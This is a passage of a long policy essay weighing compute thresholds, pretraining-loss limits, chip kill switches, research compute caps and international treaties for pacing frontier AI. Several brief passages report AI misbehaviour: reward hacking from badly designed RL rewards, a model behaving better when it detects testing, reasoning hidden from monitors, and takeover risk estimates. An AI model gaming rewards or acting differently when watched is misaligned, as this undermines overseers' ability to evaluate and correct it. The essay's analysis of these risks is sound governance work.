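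Anthropic's disclosure may also mean that Kumar and Manning's forecasts are too high. They made the forecasts in April 2025, when outsiders were overestimating how much computing it took to train the best models. If other developers also keep their training runs below 10^26 operations, fewer models will cross either threshold, and failing to cover capable models will be a bigger problem than covering too many models.

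### Thresholds as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler anticipated much of this criticism in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and think regulators should use it as a first filter, not as the only basis for deciding what a developer must do. A model above the threshold would get a closer look, including tests of what it can do, and the results would determine whether it needs safeguards.

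Compute has several advantages as a regulatory threshold. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. Auditors can check the figure afterwards and compare it between companies. It is also easy to calculate, which matters if the aim is to spare hundreds of harmless models from expensive tests. Epoch AI criticizes compute thresholds but agrees with much of this, and says they could still identify which models deserve scrutiny even if they cannot predict exactly what the models can do.

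The filter argument answers the complaint about too many models well, because the second stage can quickly release the harmless ones. It answers the complaint about missed models much less well, because a model below the threshold never reaches the second stage, however good the tests are. Heim and Koessler's advice to keep updating thresholds and combine them with other measures would help, but legislatures are slow. The supercomputer limits changed seven times in about eight years, but the President could change those without a new law.

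The best filter would therefore have a low threshold and an easy exemption for models that turn out to be harmless. The EU law comes closer to this than the American ones because its threshold is ten times lower, developers can contest the presumption, and the Commission can add models below the threshold.

### Limiting prediction error instead

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a different measure, pretraining loss, which is a model's error in predicting unseen text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by loss and use it to inform shared safety standards. Developers would agree on "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each limit until they had reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

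Loss is easy to define. A model reads a passage one fragment at a time and gives a probability p to the fragment that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −ln p over the passage:

L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

If the model always gives the right fragment a probability of one half, the loss is 0.69. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss, so here it is 2, as though the model were always choosing between two equally likely fragments. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss.

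overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives some of OpenAI's figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 was choosing between 2.7 fragments on average, and the newer model between 2.1. These seem small differences for such a large change in ability.

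Unlike a compute threshold, a limit on loss would not erode as pretraining methods improve, because it applies to the result of pretraining and not to the compute used. Pachocki also points out that developers can measure loss before reinforcement learning, the stage in which new risks may appear, and that loss doesn't max out as ordinary benchmarks do.

There may be little time to agree on a limit. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) covers OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all measured on the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, and its unreleased November model was at 0.732. At the recent rate, the company would reach that range in about two and a half to four months.

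The acceleration might be partly an artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports a concern of this kind from the philosopher Toby Ord and doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits its test data are limited. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into fragments between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift the loss even if the model's ability stays the same.

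Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures in reply. He thinks loss is an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The first is that loss does not reflect what a model learns in reinforcement learning. Kaplan used OpenAI's own models to show how much this leaves out, with scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
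|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that a low loss guarantees a certain level of ability, but a high loss does not rule out greater ability.

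History supports him up to a point. As Don't Worry About the Vase observes, the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. If the companies had agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's loss, OpenAI could still have built nearly everything it released until late 2025. Such a limit would matter more today, because OpenAI's pretraining has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3, though companies could still get around it with reinforcement learning.

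Kaplan's second drawback is that developers could easily make their loss look worse. They could change how they end a pretraining run, or train the model partly on something other than predicting the next fragment, without making the finished product less useful. This could happen even if nobody intended to cheat. Once a limit exists, developers have little reason to choose the method that gives the lower loss, because customers don't pay for that. By contrast, a company that wanted a low score on a test of the finished model's abilities would have to sell a worse product or lie about the one it had.

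Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a developer who builds a model that can never write the letter Z. Whenever a Z comes up in the test, the model gives it a probability of zero, and since −ln 0 is infinite, so is the average loss. The model could be extremely capable and would still comply with any limit. Auditors would spot this trick immediately but might miss a subtler one, and it may be unclear whether an unusual training method is a trick at all.

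The third drawback is more worrying because the limit could make AI less safe. If developers cannot improve pretraining, they will probably apply heavier reinforcement learning to smaller pretrained models. Anthropic uses thousands of environments for reinforcement learning, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to seek a high score in ways nobody wanted. Heavier training makes such habits stronger.

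Kaplan's evidence that this is the riskier route comes from four models that went through the same later stages of training. An automated audit scored them for misaligned behaviour (lower is better). 机器之心 reports that the scores fell as the pretrained models got stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

Four models from one company are not much evidence, and Kaplan calls the result preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to detect that it was being tested, and it may have behaved better because it detected this. Stronger pretraining also carries a risk. OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects monitoring models to improve too. His argument is a good reason not to limit pretraining alone, but the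 evidence so far doesn't show that limiting it would do more harm than good.

Larsen and colleagues reach a similar view. They think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build something smarter despite the limit. They also worry that companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods they couldn't yet use, and that a company could exploit all of them at once if the limit ended or the company broke its promise. Someone could also steal the methods before then. They would still support the proposal if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because they think the companies could extend an imperfect standard once it existed. That seems right if the companies do extend it, but if they treated a loss limit as the whole solution, they could easily satisfy it while their models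 kept getting more capable.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, argues that monitoring and AI's share of AI research deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance. These measurements track the dangers more directly than a count of operations does, but they are harder to turn into law. A court would have far more trouble deciding whether AI had made a company's researchers twice as productive than whether a training run had used more than 10^25 operations.

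A limit on loss or ability also becomes harder to enforce over time, even if its definition never goes out of date. As methods improve, more developers will be able to reach the forbidden level with less hardware, and regulators will have to find and test them all. An agreement among four or five companies not to go below a loss of 0.70 will not bind a laboratory that goes below 0.70 a few years later on a rented cluster and never publishes its results.

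Even at the largest companies, these measurements require more access than compute rules do. Outsiders can estimate how many chips a company has, but they can't learn the loss of an unreleased model unless the company gives them access. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to having independent evaluators work inside their offices. The evaluators will need to see the internal models, because those are the most capable. In November 2026, Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on its capability index, nearly seven points above Fable 5.2, the best model it had released.

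## How much time a temporary cut in computing power buys

Buterin's soft pause would switch off most of the world's AI chips for a year or two, which goes much further than the AI laws now in force. How much time this gains depends on how fast AI methods improve while the chips are off, and on how much that improvement relies on chips.

### How the soft pause would work

*d/acc* mentions registering chips and verifying their location as ways to prepare for a cut of 90 to 99%, then describes a more elaborate scheme in which manufacturers would build a security module into every industrial AI chip. The chip would run only with weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. If any of the three refused to sign, every such chip in the world would stop within about a week.

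Each signature would work for all chips or for none, so nobody could keep one data centre running while the others were shut down. The chips could even require proof that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain. Buterin wants an all-or-nothing system because he thinks armed forces are the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster, and governments usually exempt their own armed forces from safety rules. Governments could add such exemptions one by one to a shutdown that relied only on the law. He also dislikes the "we trust our side" thinking behind export controls and would rather limit everyone equally.

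The scheme exempts consumer hardware, so laptops would not need kill switches and small countries would not face harsh enforcement. Buterin can make this exemption because he is not aiming for a 100% cut. He also expects the weekly check to be such a nuisance that people would resist extending it to home computers. Buterin argues that the switch would do developers little harm until someone used it. He thinks a limit on hardware will keep working as technology changes, because the quality of AI has depended heavily on compute through several generations of methods.

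Most of these reasons are good, but requiring all three signatures makes it hard to keep AI running. A hack or a political dispute at one of the three bodies could shut down hospital software and the models that defenders use to find security flaws.

The switch would also take years to become effective, because chips made before the rule would lack the module. If the world's stock of AI compute doubled every year and nobody retired old chips, the new chips would make up 90% of it after 3.3 years and 99% after 6.6. Buterin was imagining dangerous AI five years away, so manufacturers would have to start installing the module almost immediately. Registration could cover the older chips in the meantime, but governments would then have to rely on legal orders and inspections again.

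### From the size of the cut to years

The earlier formula for the lag of cheaper devices also works for a pause. If the pause cuts compute by a factor k, and g now stands for better methods alone, the number of years before they make up for the cut is:

t = ln k / ln g

Estimates of g in earlier sections vary widely, but threefold and sixfold are reasonable values for progress at the frontier. The lower half of the table shows what happens if the pause also halves the pace of research.

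| Yearly algorithmic progress | 90% cut (k = 10) | 99% cut (k = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold, slowed by half | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| 3-fold, slowed by half | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |

"Slowed by half" means half as fast on a logarithmic scale. Research then takes two years to make one normal year's progress, so sixfold yearly progress becomes 2.4-fold (√6). This halves ln g, which doubles every figure in the table.

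The formula gives the time until someone could use the remaining chips to train a model from scratch that is as good as the best existing one. But the existing models would still be available after the cut, and a company could keep improving one of them with a modest amount of reinforcement learning. Progress at the frontier could therefore resume somewhat earlier than the table suggests.

Holding the frontier still for T years requires cutting computing power by a factor of at least g^T. At sixfold annual progress, a two-year pause requires a 36-fold cut, or about 97%, so the lower end of Buterin's range would be too weak and the upper end more than enough. If research slowed by half, a sixfold cut (83%) would be enough.

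### How far research depends on compute

The top half of the table assumes that researchers with a tenth of their chips would make progress as fast as before. That is very unlikely, since they need chips to test their ideas, but how much they would slow down is uncertain.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

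labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If the amount of labour, by both people and AI, stayed the same, a tenfold cut in compute would slow research by a factor of 2.8 (10^0.45), and a hundredfold cut would slow it by a factor of 7.9. If progress had been sixfold a year before the cut, the remaining chips would take 3.6 years to make up for the tenfold cut and about 20 years for the hundredfold cut.

The 20-year figure is not very reliable, because nobody has seen a research field lose 99% of its computers. Labour would also shrink rather than stay the same, since AI now does much of the coding at the leading companies and can't run without chips. That would make the slowdown worse.

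METR estimated that AI was responsible for 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that the true share is below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to also give them more chips. Tadepalli infers this from Anthropic's incentives, which are weaker evidence than a record of how each team used its chips.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that research depends even more on compute. In their model, the yearly growth rate of algorithmic efficiency A is proportional to E^λ / A^β, where E is the compute available for experiments. The term A^β represents the growing difficulty of finding new ideas as methods improve. Compute has grown fast enough to offset this difficulty. If a pause cut E and then held it constant, progress would slow at once and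 keep slowing for as long as the pause lasted. The formula ln k / ln g instead assumes a constant rate of progress.

Their main result is that if compute grows half as fast, the length of the tasks AI can complete also grows half as fast. They applied this to OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending, which slows from about 2028. AI that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029.

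Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose models share methods but differ in size. Task length rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, though it levelled off somewhat for the largest models. This supports the link between compute and ability but doesn't show whether research needs compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume that it does, and acknowledge that this assumption rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. If AI researchers could make up for missing experiments with better reasoning, a pause would slow research much less.

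A twofold slowdown therefore looks like a cautious estimate for a tenfold cut. At that rate, the effect of even a 90% cut would outlast the two-year pause Buterin has in mind.

### Moving compute away from research

Larsen and Dean's November 2026 proposal would leave the chips on and limit what companies do with them. A company could use no more than 15% of its compute for "capabilities R&D", which includes experimenting with better methods, generating training data, training stronger models, and running AI agents that help with any of these. It could use the rest to serve customers or do safety research.

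The limit depends on trustworthy records of how companies use their chips. Each company would log every job, who ran it, and how many chip-hours it took. AI and human reviewers would sort the jobs into categories. An outside auditor would check the totals before the company published them, perhaps every two weeks. In an example from Larsen and Dean, pacing reduces research from 66% of compute to 20% and raises the customers' share from 19% to 51%.

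The cap would probably be a deep cut at a real company too. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of that went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers, according to Downing (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

Tadepalli's formula can be used to check Larsen and Dean's rough estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. Cutting research's share of compute from 66% to 15% is a 4.4-fold reduction, which would slow research about twofold. A year of work would then take two years, so the estimate is about right if the intelligence explosion would otherwise have come in early 2028. If it were further away, the cap would delay it longer, but only up to a point, because 15% of a growing total also grows. If a company doubled its chips every year,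 its researchers would be back to their original amount of compute after 2.1 years.

Larsen and Dean doubt that a year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover unless a more durable regime followed. *How to pace the US frontier*, an earlier proposal from the same organisation, AI Futures Project, gives one reason for doubt. A fixed percentage limit on computing power gains most of its time while AI is still relatively weak, but time is worth more later, when the risks are greater and AI can do more of the safety research itself. The proposal's preferred regime would instead limit each company's risk, as judged by outside assessors. In an illustrative example, even that regime lowers the chance of a takeover only from 75% to about 40%.

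Defining capabilities research is the hardest part, since a lot of safety work also makes models more useful. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds AI up. They would also ignore work that uses very little compute. This makes sense for a cap on compute, but the cap would not cover a clever idea that needs few experiments.

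Auditing is also imperfect. Larsen and Dean believe strict auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If they mean percentage points, a company that reported 15% might really be using 21%, and the cut from 66% would be by a factor of 3.1 instead of 4.4. By the same formula, research would slow by a factor of 1.7 instead of 1.9, which is a tolerable loss.

Audited accounts would also help enforce other rules. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company with unmonitored chips can break nearly any restriction on AI research. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies publish how they divide their compute, and included a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures.

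The main alternative to a cap is a waiting period before a company may use a new model in its own research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed 60 to 90 days, hoping for "an extra year or two". Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. The 14-day wait to which Anthropic has committed would delay it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

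In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) favour combining a compute cap with a waiting period, because the cap slows research immediately while the waiting period helps more later. A California bill introduced on 8 December 2026 would combine them. According to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, it would apply from April 2027 to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and had trained a model with more than 10^25 operations. The spending test would catch companies that existing thresholds can miss because they keep each training run small while doing an enormous amount of research.

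### Chips and methods that pile up

Critics of temporary limits worry that AI could improve suddenly, instead of gradually, when a limit ends. Factories may have kept making chips during the pause, and researchers may have kept finding better methods, all of which companies could then use at once. Researchers call this stored-up potential an overhang. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, describes halting progress and then resuming it in a worse position as a "blunder", and prefers to adjust the speed continuously.

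AI has benefited from something like an overhang before. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* notes that chip manufacturing was already an enormous industry before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. It compares this with the World Wide Web, which spread quickly in the 1990s because offices and homes already had computers, modems and telephone lines.

To estimate roughly how much an overhang could matter, suppose the stock of chips normally doubles every year and methods improve sixfold, so that compute adjusted for better methods grows 12-fold a year. After two years without a pause, it would be 144 times its starting level. The table shows how much adjusted compute companies would have when a two-year pause ended, and how far behind the normal schedule they would be.

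| During the two-year pause | Adjusted compute at the end (start = 1) | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|
| Factories and research both continue at full speed | 144 | none |
| Factories continue, research slows by half | 24 | 9 months |
| Factories stop, research slows by half | 6 | 15 months |
| Factories and research both stop | 1 | 24 months |

The top row shows the strongest version of the overhang objection, in which AI companies make up all the progress missed during the two-year pause as soon as they can finish a training run. In the second row, which may be closer to what would happen, less than half of the two years becomes a lasting delay, and AI companies suddenly have 24 times as much adjusted compute as before the pause.

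Buterin's scheme could make the jump worse because its signatures work for all chips or none, which prevents exemptions but also rules out a gradual restart. By contrast, a regulator could raise a 15% cap a few points at a time, and the chips would earn money from customers in the meantime instead of standing idle. Companies could still prepare for the end of a limit. The AI Futures Project warns that if a pause allowed companies to run models but not train them, they might use the time to generate training data for later.

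AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* makes a good case that companies are unlikely to catch up fully after a pause with where they would otherwise have been. Impressive AI systems attract more researchers to the field, which leads to further progress, and a pause interrupts this cycle. A pause would probably reduce investment too, because investors won't pay for two years of new chips that nobody is allowed to switch on. The second row of the table is therefore too pessimistic about factories.

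AI Impacts also asks whether two years of steady progress is better than two years of no progress followed by a sudden jump of the same size. The answer depends on the danger. For a fixed danger, such as AI that can help make a pathogen, when the ability arrives matters more than how gradually it arrives, and a later date gives people more time to install air filters or stockpile masks. A sudden jump is much worse for keeping control of AI, because researchers learn how models misbehave by studying them, and a jump would skip the intermediate models they could have learned from. The overhang objection is therefore a good argument for ending a pause slowly, but a much weaker argument against pausing.

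### What an emergency year is worth

Buterin believes a year in "wartime mode" can be worth a hundred years of complacency. If he is right, even the nine-month delay in the table would be extremely valuable.

The Covid vaccines are a natural test of how much an emergency can speed up work. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and by December Britain had authorised a vaccine that had passed a large trial. The fastest vaccine before that, for mumps, took about four years, and ten years or more was common. The emergency therefore made the work roughly 4 to 15 times faster, though researchers could also draw on years of earlier work on mRNA and related viruses. Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine within days, but trials and manufacturing took most of the year. Emergencies seem to remove delays over money and permission much better than delays from biology or construction.

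In his essay, Buterin complains that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air, and that vaccine mandates caused a lasting political backlash. The pandemic also did surprisingly little to advance clean indoor air, one of the defences he most wants.

A hundredfold speed-up therefore looks like a best case for a few tasks that are mostly thinking. A tenfold speed-up would still make a two-year pause worth 20 ordinary years of preparation.

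But a pause wouldn't necessarily create wartime urgency. Covid was killing people every day, while a pause might begin after alarming test results and before any deaths. With no new models to worry about, politicians could easily turn to other issues. The feedback that AI Impacts describes would work against defenders here, because frightening new models also attract people and money to safety research. If defensive work slowed to half its usual speed, a two-year pause would produce as much of it as one ordinary year.

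Governments could also declare an emergency without pausing anything. The emergency would speed up the work, and a pause would add only the extra months in which that work can continue. In his comparison, Buterin counts both the faster work and the extra months as benefits of the pause. This is fair only if people need the shock of switching off the world's AI chips to take the danger seriously. They might, particularly if the switch-off were expensive.

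The soft pause would switch off 90 to 99% of the world's compute, including compute used to test models for dangerous behaviour or search software for flaws. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled a company that moves compute from customers to safety research, with most of the shift at the start. This lowered the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, depending on the risk assumed at full speed. Cutting capabilities research as well lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point.

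Gan's model assumes that computing power used for safety research produces useful knowledge, and it limits how long regulators may delay any AI capability, so it can't be used to show that a long delay would be useless. But it suggests that a year with chips for safety research would be much more useful than a year without them. Buterin's scheme would be better with an exception for defensive work, but he designed its signatures to rule out exceptions.

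## Proposals to make hardware limits last for decades

Some people want to keep hardware limits from wearing off rather than prepare for when they do. An early proposal came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how AI could escape human control. In *Time* magazine in March 2023, he called for a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Governments would lower the ceiling as training methods became more efficient.

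### A ceiling that falls as methods improve

If methods become g times more efficient each year, a ceiling that starts at F must fall to F/g^t after t years to keep forbidding the same ability. Yudkowsky named no starting figure, so the table uses 10^24 operations, which MIRI's researchers later proposed. It also assumes that gaming cards get 1.3 times faster each year.

| Yearly improvement in methods | Ceiling after 5 years | Ceiling after 10 years | Time a gaming card would then need to reach the 10-year ceiling |
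|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.1 × 10^22 | 9.8 × 10^20 | 9 days |
| 3-fold | 4.1 × 10^21 | 1.7 × 10^19 | 4 hours |
| 6-fold | 1.3 × 10^20 | 1.7 × 10^16 | 13 seconds |

If progress is threefold a year, then after 4.3 years a single card could break the limit by running for a year or less. From then on, enforcing the limit would mean watching individual computers. Yudkowsky's rule would keep covering the dangerous ability, but it would apply to more and more people with no interest in that ability. If the rule's limit fell to a third of its level each year, after 8.4 years it would ban even programs the size of AlphaFold.

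These figures are probably too pessimistic, because limits on compute also slow research and many methods save little at small scale. If research went half as fast, the ceiling would take ten years to fall as far as it does in five years in the table. But both effects only delay the fall, and the ceiling could stay where it is only if methods stopped improving.

### MIRI's draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) therefore also proposes restricting the research. Its draft treaty would hold AI at roughly its present level, for decades if necessary, until researchers know how to build a superintelligence safely.

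The United States and China would lead the coalition and govern it at first. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10^24, so both exceeded the upper limit. People could keep using both models, but nobody could train another on that scale.

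A coalition of governments would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence work, and move the chips it found into monitored facilities. Outside those facilities, nobody would be allowed to gather more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Factories would have to account for every new chip. The coalition would first use export controls and sanctions against countries that stayed out or cheated, and could go as far as disrupting their AI projects.

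If an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 of them, the number set by the chip rule, need 18 days to pass 10^22 operations and about five years to reach 10^24. A small group could therefore quite easily evade the monitoring that starts at 10^22, but not the ban that starts at 10^24.

### Why the treaty restricts research

That margin would not last long if methods kept improving. At a threefold improvement each year, 16 chips running for a year could do the work of a 10^24 run after a year and a half. Scher and colleagues point out that the smallest cluster governments must monitor would also have to shrink to a third of its size each year. A 16-chip threshold would fall to about five chips after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three.

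They also worry about sudden improvements, which would give governments no such warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about as much as two years of ordinary progress. A new approach to AI that doesn't use deep learning might need so little computing that limits on chips would never have worked against it.

The treaty would therefore prohibit research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, or that helps people evade monitoring. It would exempt work on narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs use only methods on an agreed list. An unfamiliar method would be a sign of banned research. The checks would also prevent a secret project from testing its ideas at scale on monitored chips.

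MIRI's researchers argue that limits on chips would not be enough to stop this research. They cite early evidence that about two-thirds of recent innovations in AI took less computing power than 16 H100s provide. That may understate how much the limits would help, because a count of innovations gives a minor improvement the same weight as the transformer. If a few methods that work best at large scale account for most progress, as Gundlach and colleagues found, denying researchers large clusters would prevent much more than a third of that progress. But new methods would still appear, and a treaty meant to last decades would not stay effective if many did.

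### What a research ban would cost

Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They expect only thousands or tens of thousands of people to have the relevant skills, and they would monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. They point out that the United States already restricts the publication of nuclear research.

Nuclear weapons research is easier to separate from other research than AI research is. AI research is mostly mathematics and programming, and the same idea may improve both a weather forecast and a language model. MIRI's researchers have not settled on a working definition of restricted research. Under a ban without one, a graduate student who found a faster way to train neural networks would have to guess whether publishing it was a crime, and many students would avoid the field. The ban would also restrict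 safety research, because much of it makes models more useful too.

The draft treaty has other drawbacks, most of which Scher and colleagues list themselves. People would go without the benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, and a government could abuse its powers to track researchers and monitor computing. They answer that the present course is worse because it might leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. That is a good answer if superintelligence is close, but if it is decades away for other reasons, the treaty would bring these drawbacks to prevent something that was not about to happen.

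The plan has also become weaker since 2025. Scher and colleagues wanted governments to stop before AI could automate much of its own development, because after that governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. Enforcing a research ban by monitoring human researchers does little to stop an AI from doing research on a private computer. AI already does much of the coding at the leading companies, and open-weight models are months behind the leading models, so this problem may arise before any treaty is in place.

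### Plan A's rising ceiling

Plan A, the proposed US-Chinese agreement, would let AI keep improving and make all AI research public. In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the two countries reach the deal in 2029, a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived, and delay superintelligence until 2040. The scenario also includes Plan S, a long shutdown close to what MIRI wants. A member of the AI Futures Project wrote that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

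In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains how the deal would work. The two governments would first order the few companies that make AI chips to sell only to licensed customers. They would then trace existing chips and expect to find 98.5% of them. The chips would move to licensed data centres where each country could audit the other's work. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to build.

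Both countries would then raise a shared ceiling on AI abilities. In the mid-2030s, they would stop raising it at about the level of the best human experts, and use AI of that level to work out how to make smarter AI safe.

Alexander argues that keeping the ceiling fixed would be dangerous because the deal might not last long. The nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years before it began to collapse, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. Plan A therefore lets its hardware limits wear off and aims to finish the safety work before they do.

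Most of the improvement under the deal would come from larger computers, because governments can guard chips but can't take back ideas once they are published. Publishing everything should also make companies less eager to look for better methods, since competitors could copy any new method at once. If the two governments thought a method was too dangerous, they could forbid companies to use it.

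Some readers objected that a hidden project could use the same published methods, and wanted penalties for researchers who share them. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that such penalties would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe, but was open to them if governments were willing to impose them. According to another reply, if American and Chinese officials still shared the secret methods with each other, either government could use them to cheat. Secrecy would therefore help more against criminals and small countries than against the two governments most able to run a hidden project.

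### When a university could train it

Deals of this kind are trustless, meaning that neither side can cheat, so neither has to believe the other's promises. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that such deals "become impossible" once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

He expects this to take a few decades, which depends almost entirely on how well the deal holds back new methods. Suppose that a dangerous AI first takes 10^28 operations to train, and that a university has 1,000 H100s, which perform about 1.3 × 10^25 operations in a year. The university then falls short by a factor of about 800. By the lag formula used earlier, with hardware improving 1.3-fold a year, it catches up after:

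- 4.9 years if methods keep improving threefold a year
- 8.2 years if research slows by half
- 25 years if methods stop improving altogether

Only the last of these spans decades. Plan A needs to last only from 2029 to 2040, but even that requires research to slow by more than half. Public research and weaker profits might slow it that much, but this would be difficult because companies and universities could read every new result and would be free to improve on it.

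### Could a hidden project get there first?

The other threat to the deal is the 1.5% of chips that inspectors would not find. Astral Codex Ten reports the AI Futures Project's calculation that a government training a secret AI on those chips would need somewhat more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

The estimate is easy to reconstruct roughly. In the scenario, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of some 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. This is about 30 times less than a leading company had before the deal. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, the AI Futures Project assumes that ten times more compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the hidden project has r times less compute, it is slower by a factor of:

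5^(log₁₀ r)

For r = 30, this is about 11. The deal begins one year before superintelligence would have arrived, so the hidden project needs about 11 years to do that year's work.

The number of chips is the weakest part of this calculation. If the missing 1.5% were a share of all 200 million chips and one project controlled them all, it would have 3 million, a fifth as many as a leading company. Work that takes the company a year would then take the project about three years. The longer estimate assumes that other people hold most of the missing chips, or that inspectors account for more than 98.5% of all chips. The result also depends on the exponent. With the value Tadepalli uses for compute alone, the original project would be only 4.6 times slower, though having fewer AI workers would slow it further.

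Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips can go missing. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. So smugglers had probably moved more computing power than the hidden project has in the scenario. But they only had to evade the United States, and many of the chips probably went to ordinary Chinese data centres that a joint inspection would find. The chips would also be old by 2029, and some would have failed.

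A hidden project could catch up faster by using published methods and leaks from legal companies. One of Plan A's designers estimates that it could use about 38% of those companies' progress this way. But it would have to keep its staff quiet and its electricity use hidden for a decade, and it couldn't easily replace broken chips. Members of the team put the danger from hidden projects at roughly 10 to 20%.

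They worry more about the deal itself, which they think has about an even chance of collapsing or badly weakening within ten years. If that risk stayed constant, a treaty would have a one-in-four chance of lasting 20 years and a one-in-eight chance of lasting 30. MIRI's treaty would face similar odds unless leaders were much more frightened than they are in Plan A, as the treaty's designers assume they would be.

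### The dry-tinder objection

Forethought warns that if a deal collapses, companies can use the compute overhang built up under it to race. Under Plan A, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Under the AI Futures Project's own assumption, an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks after a collapse in 2033, and less than a day after one in 2040.

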